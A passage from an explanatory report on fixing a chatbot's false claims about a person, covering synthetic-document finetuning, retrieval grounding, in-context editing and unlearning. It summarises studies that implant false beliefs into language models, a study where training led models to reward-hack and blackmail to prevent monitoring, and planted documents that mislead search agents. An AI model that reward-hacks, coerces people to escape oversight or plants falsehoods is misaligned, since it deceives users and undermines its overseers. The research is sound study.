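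Debunking a falsehood may therefore fail to correct it. A document that reads "Some websites wrongly reported that Nora Veldt took bribes" repeats the accusation, and a model trained on it may come to believe the accusation despite the word "wrongly." Slocum and colleagues did not test debunkings, which also give the true account, so the risk is uncertain. It still seems safer to write documents that describe what Veldt did and leave out the accusation.

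### What the web text prevents

A model trained without the ordinary web pages tends to bring up the new claim where it doesn't belong. For example, one implanted claim was about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. A model trained only on documents about this claim could mention the drug when a user asked what to consider before choosing a career in healthcare policy. Because so many of its training texts were about the drug, giving the subject a higher probability in every context had reduced the training loss.

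Mixing in web pages weakens this habit because half of the texts are about something else. The tag helps even more because the model learns to associate the subject with the tag, which does not appear in users' questions. With both measures, the models still mentioned the subject slightly more often than before training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that using fewer documents or more unrelated text also reduces the bias in a model's activations. But using fewer documents can also weaken the belief.

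A chatbot that mentions Veldt whenever someone asks about jobs in a port would be a new problem for her, even if everything it wrote was true. An operator can check for this by asking related questions that don't name her and counting how often the chatbot mentions her.

### The 24 implanted claims

Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether a model believes an implanted claim or only repeats it. They measured belief depth, meaning how far the claim generalizes, whether it survives challenge, and whether the model represents it internally like genuine knowledge. They implanted 24 false claims of four kinds, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct:

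| Kind of claim | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Contradicts some training text, but is conceivable |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts world knowledge on closer inspection |
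| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

The researchers compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. AlphaEdit can't take in a long account, so they split each universe context into single-sentence edits. In the behavioral tests, another language model judged whether each answer fitted the implanted claim or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers.

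To test generality, they used tasks that depended on a claim without stating it. One false claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, not 350°F. They asked the model to write software for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast the ovens wear out. Models changed by prompting or SDF usually applied the false temperature in such tasks. Models edited with AlphaEdit rarely did.

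The robustness tests measured whether models kept the implanted claim when it was challenged. In one, the researchers told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer according to what it really believed. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the claim. In a third, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, and AlphaEdit did poorly here too. Models trained with SDF mostly kept the claim, and some defended it with details from the universe context.

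When Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, its belief in the implanted claims did not consistently fall, and it switched sides in at most 10% of cases. The beliefs also carried over to Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. Churina and colleagues found imperfect transfer between languages, perhaps because their largest model had only 7 billion parameters. An operator correcting a small model should probably include documents in each language its users speak.

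### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues first trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claims. Whether the claims were implanted by prompting or SDF, the probe classed most of them as true and the facts they replaced as false. The main exceptions were the egregious claims. The result is misleading for prompting, because the prompted models often dropped the claim when challenged.

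A second, much stricter test used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the model and added 20 topics they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to separate true from false statements, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The implanted true claims kept the probe from succeeding merely by recognizing synthetic material. The probe still identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it failed on all the SDF claims about events after the training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events.

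| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the claim in related tasks | Usually | Rarely | Usually |
| Keeps the claim when challenged | Often not | Rarely | Usually |
| Ordinary probe classes the claim as true | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| Stricter probe fails to detect the falsehood | Rarely | Rarely | For the most plausible claims |

A detection by the stricter probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim. The synthetic documents contained words such as "surprising" more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on such differences. However, some of the probe's components responded to hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the model may store part of the implanted material as something closer to a supposition than a belief.

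AlphaEdit's much higher scores on CounterFact came from an easier test. The comparison with SDF is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which its developers designed for short facts, not long narratives. Slocum and colleagues gave it more rewordings of each fact, but its results did not consistently improve. These results give an operator little reason to avoid an edit that only changes Veldt's job title, but they are a reason not to use one to change everything that follows from her role in the case.

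### Claims the model finds implausible

SDF worked less well on egregious claims. A model trained to believe in inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but it identified the error when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated the law. It therefore did not believe the law in the sense used here.

How probable the model found a claim before training was a good predictor of success, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. More documents also helped with the least plausible claims. For one of them, belief on open-ended questions was 80% with 40,000 different documents but only 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents for the same number of training steps.

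A true account of Veldt should be among the easier claims to implant. If the model was guessing about her, it has learned little that contradicts the correction, as with events after its training data ended. If it learned a false report, her case is closer to the golfer's. The unedited model already favored many claims in the easiest group, so success there is less impressive than it looks. Some true corrections will also seem implausible to a model, such as a recent finding that overturns medical advice found in thousands of older texts.

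### Worse behavior after further training

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested how an implanted belief affects what a model learns next, which Slocum and colleagues had not done. They studied reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by ending a program before any of its tests can run. Models that learn to do this can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable can prevent this effect.

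Jose and Stastny tried to get the same effect in advance. They generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, describing reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these and an equal number of ordinary documents. On 11 tests, most of them adapted from Slocum and colleagues, the model seemed to have accepted the idea. It described reward hacking favorably, kept to this view in debates and judged its own cheating more kindly.

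They then used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, so that the model learned to cheat. Afterwards they measured misalignment by averaging ten scores, including how often the model blackmailed someone to prevent monitoring. The documents had made misalignment worse. The four runs that started from the SDF model scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without SDF scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Putting the same idea in the prompt during reinforcement learning did prevent misalignment, so the idea itself was not the problem.

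Some of the difference was there before the reinforcement learning. SDF alone raised the blackmail score from about 0 to about 0.9, for reasons that Jose and Stastny could not fully explain. Without that test, the average scores were:

| Model | Before learning to cheat | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| With SDF | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The increase was about four times as large with SDF, so the blackmail test does not explain the result. SDF raised misalignment before reinforcement learning, and diluting the synthetic documents with more ordinary text did not remove this effect.

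### Adding an association or overriding one

Jose and Stastny think SDF failed because it had to override an existing association. The original model presumably already linked reward hacking with bad behavior. The documents were supposed to break that link but may have strengthened it by mentioning the subject so often.

For comparison, they used about 19,000 documents to create a new link in the model between reward hacking and consequentialism (the view that only results determine whether an act is right). After the same reinforcement learning, this model gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had that effect alone. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that synthetic documents can determine which values a model takes from later training.

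The distinction is plausible but not firmly established. Jose and Stastny tested one example of each kind, in one model and one training environment. They acknowledge that the first set of documents also added a new link between reward hacking and being helpful. Reward hacking may also be more strongly connected to misbehavior in the original training text than most subjects are. And 200 million tokens is very little compared with the hundreds of billions or trillions used in pretraining, so a larger set of documents might have worked.

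If the model was guessing about Veldt, the documents mainly add information about her, but if it learned the falsehood from a report, they must override what it learned. One report about an obscure official probably creates a much weaker link than the one Jose and Stastny tried to break. In both cases, the model keeps its general expectation that people named in bribery reports are the accused. Thousands of new documents would also tie Veldt's name more closely to bribery. If later training weakened the details but left that tie, she could be worse off than before. No one has tested this, but an operator should repeat the questions about her after each round of training.

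### Has anyone tested a true correction?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from implanting false or contested claims, not from repairs. Slocum and colleagues did implant 20 true claims, but as a control for the stricter probe, not to correct errors the model had been making.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, come closer to testing what happens when new training contradicts what a model believes. They chose 12 recent facts that Qwen3.6-27B clearly preferred to false alternatives, then trained copies of it on questions and answers asserting the false version of each. The answers in one version of the training data came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false, while those in the other came from a model given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true.

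All the models trained on the first version stated the false claim, but a probe showed that some still represented the true one more strongly. Those models gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with a correlation across the facts of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The coherent story caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and it usually left the model representing the false claim as true. This favors giving the model a detailed account, as SDF does, over a bare instruction to assert something, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test SDF itself.

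Copies trained on the true versions showed no increase in misalignment, but this is only mildly reassuring for a repair because the model already believed those facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that an update that contradicts a model's knowledge looks the same to the model whether or not it is true. If so, a chatbot that learns to call Veldt a whistleblower while still representing her as a convict could have the same problem as a model trained to state a falsehood. Testing the chatbot with a probe as well as questions would be worthwhile, even though probes can mislead.

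Two other studies cover parts of a repair. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) presents new facts in background stories, then trains the model on questions that combine them with other facts. This substantially improved reasoning with the updated facts in Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B and preserved factual accuracy. However, one of its tests uses the invented changes in *MQuAKE*, and the added questions mean that it doesn't test documents alone. *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs’ Reasoning*, by Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, starts from false beliefs that models use when they answer questions. It suppresses those beliefs and strengthens true ones through unlearning rather than training on documents.

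Tests with real events are also rare. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) reports no known earlier work that generated complex, realistic data about real-world events to update models on the future. None of these studies took a false claim that a deployed chatbot had made about a real person, trained the model on documents giving the true account, and then measured belief depth.

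True corrections may work at least as well as false ones because the true account of Veldt agrees with the court records and perhaps with articles the model has already read. The documents may therefore only have to make a stored fact easier to recall. But the effect of SDF seems to depend on how plausible a claim is to the model, and the true account has no advantage in plausibility if the false report was more common.

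### Costs and side effects

Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 per claim to generate 40,000 documents with Claude Haiku 3.5, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and 10,000 would cost about $20 with Haiku at the same rate. Repeating a smaller set several times also worked for the more plausible claims. These figures exclude training, fact-checking and later tests, which are likely to cost more for a claim about a real person.

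A company without access to the weights may be able to use a version of the method. Slocum and colleagues could not train OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on plain documents, so they finetuned them on synthetic chats that supported the claims. This worked very well, especially on the largest model. A developer that offers finetuning therefore also lets its customers correct a model's false beliefs or implant new ones.

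It is less clear how well SDF would handle thousands of complaints. Most of the experiments implanted one claim at a time, and the test with 40 claims in one model measured probe results, not whether the model used each claim in its answers.

Training on false claims may also make a model worse at distinguishing true from false statements in general. The forum post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used a probe to estimate how probable simple true and false statements seemed to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The average gap between the probabilities for true and false statements was 0.88 before training and between 0.67 and 0.78 after SDF on three egregious falsehoods. It stayed at 0.88 after training on neutral conversations about booking trips and was 0.89 after training on truthful conversations. This suggests a true correction would do less damage. But training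 on math problems reduced the gap to 0.75, so a change of subject can have a similar effect without any false claims.

The same post found that related beliefs did not always change to match. After training on false baking advice, the 8-billion-parameter model's average probability for the advice rose by 0.38, while its probability for likely consequences fell by 0.02. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the consequences became more probable, but so did some unrelated claims. These results are less encouraging than those from Slocum and colleagues, but they are weaker evidence about a plausible correction in a large model because the models were much smaller, the claims were all egregious and each group had only 20 statements.

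The documents can also introduce new falsehoods. One universe context credited an invented researcher, Elena Marconi, with a discovery about financial markets. When Slocum and colleagues asked the trained model to improve a trading program, the model cited her work as the basis for its plan. A sample document from Jose and Stastny contains invented experts, quotations and accident statistics. A generator producing thousands of varied documents about Veldt could make up a newspaper interview or a colleague who took bribes, and the chatbot might then repeat these as facts about real people.

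An operator can reduce this risk by varying the format, the audience and the question each document answers, while taking every statement about a person from a checked record. Software can compare each document with that record before training and reject any with unsupported names or dates. These documents will be more repetitive than those in the experiments, so the correction may not change the model's answers to indirect questions such as the employer's.

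## Grounding the answer in retrieved sources

An operator who has written an accurate account of Nora Veldt's case can use retrieval grounding to give it to the model along with the question, instead of training the model on it. *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) dates the method to 2020 and gives two advantages over using a model alone: the operator can update the document collection without retraining, and the answer can cite its sources so that users can check them. But the system has to give the model the correction again for every question.

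### From the question to the cited answer

The first step is deciding whether to search. An operator can require a search every time, but many chatbots leave the choice to the model, which may skip it for familiar subjects. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5, when asked for the publication details of popular scientific papers, skipped the search 12.2% of the time. That did little harm, because its answers without a search were about 85% accurate. But if press coverage has made Veldt's name familiar, the chatbot might rely on its memory even though it is wrong.

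Next, the model writes a query. The query "Nora Veldt bribery conviction" is already based on the false answer and will favor pages about convictions. *AlphaEval* (2026) describes a similar problem in research tasks. Models that searched for AI startups got mostly news of successful funding rounds, and none of them went on to search for failures or bankruptcies.

A search engine then ranks passages. Keyword search scores a passage by the query words it contains. Embedding search turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers, *q* and *d*, and compares their directions:

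similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

A value near 1 means the two lists point in almost the same direction. The score measures how alike the texts are, not whether either is true. "Veldt took bribes" and "Veldt reported bribes" may both score highly, and a false article whose wording is closer to the question can outrank a court's press release.

Search also works less well when the documents are in a different language from the question. In *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 questions from recent Wikipedia articles and the pages those articles cite. They scored each search method from 0 to 100 by how well it placed the relevant documents among the top five results. With English questions, keyword search scored 75.6 when the documents were in English but 13.4 when they were in other languages. One embedding search scored 69.4 and 50.2, and 82.8 and 67.9 after a second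 model re-ranked its results. If only newspapers in Veldt's own language covered the trials, an English keyword search would probably miss that coverage.

The software then places the best passages in the prompt, sometimes only as short excerpts. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) found that models ran more searches than they opened pages, which suggests that they tend to work from the excerpts. An excerpt could shorten "Nora Veldt's evidence got several colleagues convicted of bribery" to "Nora Veldt … convicted of bribery". When Do and colleagues gave two smaller models more documents, the models declined less often, so they gave more wrong answers as well as more correct ones.

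Finally, the model writes the answer and cites its sources. It may attach a detail from one result to a person in another, an error that accounted for about 10% of the failures in *AlphaEval*'s research tasks. It may also accept a false premise in a question such as "How long was Nora Veldt's prison sentence?" In tests by Do and colleagues, GPT-5 recognized only 50.5% of questions with a false detail built in, and GPT-4.1 only 2.8%, even with retrieved documents.

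If each of the five steps worked for 95% of questions, independently of the others, all five would work for only 77% of them (0.95⁵).

### A store of corrections

An operator can keep a store of approved corrections, instead of relying on the open web, and insert the one that matches the question into the prompt. Researchers call this in-context editing when the aim is to override a particular fact and leave others alone. Veldt's entry might state that she reported the bribery and that prosecutors never charged her. Fu and colleagues trained a model to reason from such entries, but the method also works with an unmodified model, so a company with only API access can use it.

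The main difficulty is finding the right entry. The software usually inserts the closest match if its similarity to the question exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is too low, a user who asks about Nora Feldt, the official who really was convicted, may get an answer based on Veldt's entry. If it is too high, a question about "the former head of procurement" may retrieve nothing. And nothing in a request to list officials convicted of bribery points the software to Veldt's entry. The operator can reduce this last problem by searching the store again with the model's draft answer. If the draft names Veldt, the software inserts her entry and has the model write a new answer, which adds some delay.

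Inserting a correction can also change answers about other people. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, build the inserted text from three kinds of example. For Veldt, they might look like this:

| Type | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | States the new fact | Nora Veldt's role in the bribery case was → whistleblower |
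| Update | States it in other words | In the port authority scandal, Nora Veldt acted as → whistleblower |
| Retain | Protects a neighboring fact | Nora Feldt's role in the bribery case was → convicted official |

Too many "retain" examples can stop the correction from working, while too few let it spread to neighboring facts. The researchers therefore trained a small model to choose and order the examples. Training rewarded successful corrections and penalized failing on a reworded question or changing a neighboring fact. With Llama-3.2-3B, corrections succeeded 91.1% of the time, compared with 87.1% for the best earlier method of this kind. The share of neighboring facts preserved rose from 41.0% to 63.4%, while success on reworded questions fell from 79.1% to 77.7%.

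More than a third of the neighboring answers still changed, even though the weights stayed the same. Llama-3.2-3B is a very small model, and a larger one would probably distinguish Veldt from Feldt more reliably. Unlike a bad edit to the weights, a bad entry can also damage only the conversations in which it appears.

### Correct documents and wrong memories

The prompt and the weights both influence each token the model writes, so a correct document doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Do and colleagues first asked their questions without documents to see what each model could answer from memory. They then supplied five retrieved documents and split the results by whether the search had found all the relevant ones. The table gives the share of correct answers, leaving out questions with a false detail:

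| Answer from memory | Search | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Succeeded | 96.9% | 97.4% | 93.7% |
| Correct | Failed | 87.9% | 68.9% | 68.2% |
| Not correct | Succeeded | 84.4% | 87.7% | 82.7% |
| Not correct | Failed | 53.7% | 52.7% | 41.9% |

The third row is closest to Veldt's situation. All eight models in the study scored between 82% and 88% on it, so an accurate document usually corrects the answer. This row combines wrong answers from memory with admissions of ignorance, which are presumably easier to correct. But the remaining 12–18% are not all cases in which the model relied on a false memory, since a model can also misread a document. The surprisingly high scores in the last row probably mean that some of the other documents contained the answer or a useful hint.

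### Wrong documents and correct memories

Models follow false documents just as readily. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and put one sentence asserting a false answer before each question. In a second test, each model answered the question first and then saw the false sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. In a third, with 100 of the questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The models gave the false answer this often:

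| Model | False sentence alone | After answering first | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

Without the false sentence, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%, so the models often had no correct memory to override. But when the prompt included their earlier answers, GPT-5.5 and Claude followed the false sentence about equally often whether those answers had been right or wrong. Llama switched more often when its earlier answer had been wrong (83% against 57%). This is mildly encouraging for Veldt, because it suggests that a false memory is no harder to override than a true one.

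If a model follows documents regardless of whether they are true, its accuracy depends mostly on theirs. Let *f* be the chance that it follows the document, *a* the chance that the document is right and *m* the chance that its memory is right. Then

accuracy = *fa* + (1 − *f*)*m*

which exceeds *m* only when *a* is greater than *m*. For Veldt, *m* is 0, so with *f* at 98% and documents that are right 90% of the time, accuracy rises to 88%. For a capital city that the model gets right 99% of the time, the same documents would lower accuracy to about 90%. Retrieval therefore helps most with obscure subjects, provided that the documents about them are good.

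One false document can mislead a model even when the search also returns true ones. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) gave models an invented internet with thousands of truthful articles and put one false article at the top of the search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it could open other pages and run unlimited searches. The accuracy of people using the same search tool fell from 98% to 93%. The problem seems to persist in newer models. In *DRNOISE* (2026), which tests agents on research tasks, adding a single misleading document lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7%. GPT-5.4 adopted the document's false value on 80.4% of the tasks it had solved without it, and the corresponding rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash was 72.6%.

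Both experiments used planted documents designed to mislead. They show what could happen if someone published a convincing page about Veldt's "conviction" and got it to the top of the search results, but not how often ordinary searches go wrong.

### What changes the balance

Telling a model which source to trust had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's tests, but this instruction is less dependable when documents are more persuasive. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge. It chose the answer it had originally favored 89.2% of the time when given a passage that agreed, 71.8% when given an implausible passage that disagreed, and 33.7% when the disagreeing passage was plausible. These plausible passages came from real disputes with more than one acceptable answer, whereas Jeripity Venkata used single false sentences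 and warned the models about errors.

The reverse instruction, to rely only on the passage, can fail too. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 this instruction, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that matched its beliefs. A true correction that seems implausible to the model might therefore need more evidence than one about Veldt.

How a document presents its claim also affects whether a model uses it. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Replacing the bare statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the document's answer in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. Veldt's entry should therefore be a short account with dates and sources rather than a single sentence. In some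 models, the wording of the question had an even larger effect, changing how often they relied on memory by up to 95 points.

Larger models relied more on memory in these experiments, partly because small models had fewer facts to recall. Well-known facts were also harder to override in most of the models, though not in the largest, Qwen3-32B. Jeripity Venkata found the same pattern when models had answered first: GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer for 94.6% of the least-known subjects and 71.0% of the best-known. Veldt is obscure, so the chatbot is likely to follow a document about her over its memory, whether or not the document is accurate. It may do so less often if it has called her a convict earlier in the conversation.

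When several documents disagree, repetition can sway a model more than independent evidence. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave models up to ten documents opposing their initial answer to a yes-or-no question. Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer in 69.8% of cases when the documents paraphrased one another and in 62.9% when they were distinct. Models also gave more weight to documents near the beginning. A dozen websites copying one garbled report about Veldt could therefore outweigh two independent, accurate reports. An operator can remove near-copies before they reach the prompt and place the approved entry first.

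### How often search-backed answers are wrong

A false claim in a search-backed answer can have three different causes, and each needs a different fix:

| Cause | What the cited page contains | Example | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | The same false claim | A news site reports that a court convicted Veldt | Correct or exclude the page |
| Misread source | Something that contradicts the claim | The page names her as a witness, but the answer makes her a defendant | Compare the answer with the page |
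| No source | Nothing about the claim | The page describes the trials without naming her, but the answer adds her conviction | Remove the unsupported claim |

The false link between companies in the Munich ruling belongs in the last row. A model can also contradict a page it has read correctly if it answers from memory instead, and the output alone doesn't show whether this or a misreading caused the contradiction.

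In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) measured the last two causes. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 AI Overviews. They used a language model to split these into 98,020 claims and compare each with the cited pages. The model classified 11.0% of the claims as lacking proper support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed about 1.4%. For example, one overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but its source described a flight around the Moon without entering orbit.

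The true rate may be lower because the researchers did not read cited posts on social media and video sites. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, about 5.3% would remain unsupported. Weather pages also changed before the researchers could save them. The automatic checker seems reliable, since it agreed with human reviewers on 98 of 100 sampled claims.

But these figures measure only whether a source supports a claim, so a false claim copied accurately from a source counts as supported. Xu and colleagues also found that the overviews represented credible sources about as faithfully as less credible ones, so restricting a chatbot to reputable newspapers would not prevent it from misrepresenting them.

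A second study tested whether the answers were right. Engadget's report on the Munich ruling, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026), mentions a recent study that found incorrect information and unsupported facts in AI Overviews. The description matches an analysis by the AI company Oumi for the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi ran 4,326 searches with questions from SimpleQA. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer model.

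Oumi's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), breaks down the 1,609 overviews from the later round that Oumi could fully assess. Of these, 39% gave the right answer and had support for every claim, 52% gave the right answer but included at least one unsupported claim, and 9% gave a wrong answer. On 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both rounds, correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

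Oumi counted 33% of claims as unsupported, three times the rate that Xu and colleagues found. Oumi checked claims only against the text fragments that Google linked to, while Xu and colleagues read whole pages. Oumi's questions were also deliberately difficult. The results for whole overviews are closer. Xu and colleagues found support for every claim in 41.9% of overviews. Their overviews contained about 13 claims each, compared with three in Oumi's study, so most had at least one unsupported claim despite the low rate per claim.

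Google told reporters that Oumi's study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three points of each other on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version. That answers the objection about errors but not the one about ordinary searches. Oumi also used its own claim-checking model as the judge, and checked only a small sample of that model's judgments by hand. The 91% figure is best read as accuracy on hard factual questions, not the accuracy of AI Overviews in general.

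### What remains in the weights

An entry in the store, like a block, can take effect the day Veldt complains, but it also gives users the true account. An employer can read the cited court record.

Many users won't check the sources. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. Asking the model to explain its answer is a poor substitute for checking. When Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document had affected its answer most, it named the right one for only 26% of 200 questions. The operator needs separate software to compare each answer with its sources if citations are to be dependable, a comparison the Munich judges thought Google could make.

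The larger weakness is that the correction disappears when a user switches search off. This may also be true of ChatGPT's corrected answer about Arve Hjalmar Holmen. If the search finds nothing useful, the model may guess or decline to answer. When searches failed in the tests by Do and colleagues, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 18.1% of the time and declined 26.5% of the time, while GPT-4.1 mini gave a wrong answer 35.3% of the time. *AlphaEval* also found that models whose searches failed used outdated training data instead, without mentioning any uncertainty.

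Even with the entry in the prompt, the model may not stick to it, since Slocum and colleagues found that prompted models often abandoned a claim when challenged. The operator should therefore reinsert Veldt's entry at every turn of a conversation about her, and test whether the model still follows it when a user insists that she went to prison.

Those tests should use the same search tool as the deployed chatbot. In *LiveNewsBench*, switching from the researchers' search setup to the developer's own raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 16% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 42%. The operator can also require a lookup whenever Veldt's name appears in the question or the draft answer, instead of leaving the decision to the model. If the lookup fails, the chatbot should say it has no reliable information about her rather than answer from memory.

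## Whether the old answer comes back

The old claim about Nora Veldt can return even after an operator changes the weights, because users will ask questions the operator didn't test, and the operator will probably train or compress the model again.

| Route | Example | Who causes it |
|---|---|---|
| A reworded question | "How did the bribery case end for Nora Veldt?" | Any user |
| Another language | The same question in the language of the trial coverage | Any user |
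| An indirect task | "Which of these applicants should we interview?" | Any user |
| The old answer in the conversation | "Wasn't Veldt convicted? What is she known for?" | Any user |
| Later finetuning | Training the chatbot to handle customer complaints | The operator or a business customer |
| Compression | Storing the weights in fewer bits to save memory | The operator or whoever hosts the model |

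People can also recover suppressed answers with prompts written for that purpose. If they have the weights, they can do so by reading the activations or training the model on the removed material. Such experiments are good evidence of what the weights still contain, but they don't show that ordinary users will see the old answer.

### Three ways to unlearn

Unlearning is meant to leave a model as it would have been without certain training data. Retraining from scratch without the data would do this exactly, but it costs too much for a large model. Developers instead finetune the existing model on a forget set, such as texts that call Veldt a convict, and a retain set of material the model should keep.

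Gradient difference makes the forget set less probable and continues ordinary training on the retain set. It minimizes

*L*(retain) − *L*(forget)

where *L* is the loss, which is lower when the model finds a text more probable. *L*(forget) has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it until the model stops working. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that a version without the retain set seemed to forget almost everything, but only because the model had become nearly useless.

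Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. It tracks *r*, the probability the model now gives the unwanted text divided by the probability the original model gave it. Each step away from that text has the weight

2*r*ᵝ / (1 + *r*ᵝ)

which starts at 1 and approaches 0 as *r* falls. The constant β controls how soon the brake takes effect. With β at 0.1, the weight is still 0.54 when the text has become 22,000 times less probable, so NPO can keep pushing an answer down long after users have stopped seeing it.

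Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains a model by pushing one layer's activations on forget-set text toward a random direction, so later layers receive something close to noise whenever the forgotten subject comes up. The training is also meant to preserve the model's normal behavior on retain-set text.

### Models with known contents

Developers normally don't know what remains in the weights after unlearning, so they can't check whether their tests for leftover knowledge work. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) built models with known contents to check these tests.

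Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a birth city, chosen from 12. Two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, learned the cities of 108 of these people. Kaleem then compared three versions of each model on 48 of the 108:

- The present version had learned the 48 cities.
- The absent version had gone through the same training without them.
- The suppressed version had learned them and then unlearned them with NPO, but only in its upper layers. The lower layers stayed exactly as they were, so they still encoded the cities.

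The comparisons use a measure called AUROC. If one of the 48 people is picked at random from each of two versions, AUROC is the probability that the first has the higher score on a given test, with ties counted as half. At 0.5 the test doesn't distinguish the versions, and at 0 or 1 it separates them perfectly.

Kaleem could not distinguish the suppressed versions from the absent ones by asking questions. AUROC was 0.52–0.55 for the original wordings and 0.51–0.58 for paraphrases. Three internal tests did better: a probe, the logit lens, and a relearning test. The logit lens turns a middle layer's activations directly into word predictions. For the relearning test, Kaleem finetuned each model on half of the forgotten people and measured how much its answers improved for the other half.

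The table compares each model with the absent version. It also includes two models on which Kaleem used ordinary unlearning, without freezing the lower layers to preserve the facts.

| Test | Suppressed versions | NPO on Qwen3 | RMU on Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.81–0.91 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Logit lens | 0.88–1.00 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
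| Probability of the forgotten city | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

The probe indicated that NPO and RMU had removed the cities, but the relearning test indicated that they had not. The relearning result for NPO is not far from 0.5, and Kaleem ran that test against only one absent version, but GPT-2 showed the same disagreement. The tests may disagree because the weights stay close to their earlier values even when the activations no longer carry a signal that a simple probe can read. A negative probe result is therefore not enough to show that a claim is gone.

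These models have only 124 million and 596 million parameters, and the facts are single words about 48 people. The results may differ for a larger model, or for an accusation that includes a court, a year and a sentence. Kaleem also has no results for gradient difference, because that method never made either model forget the cities without damaging its general language ability too much.

### An answer that is too improbable

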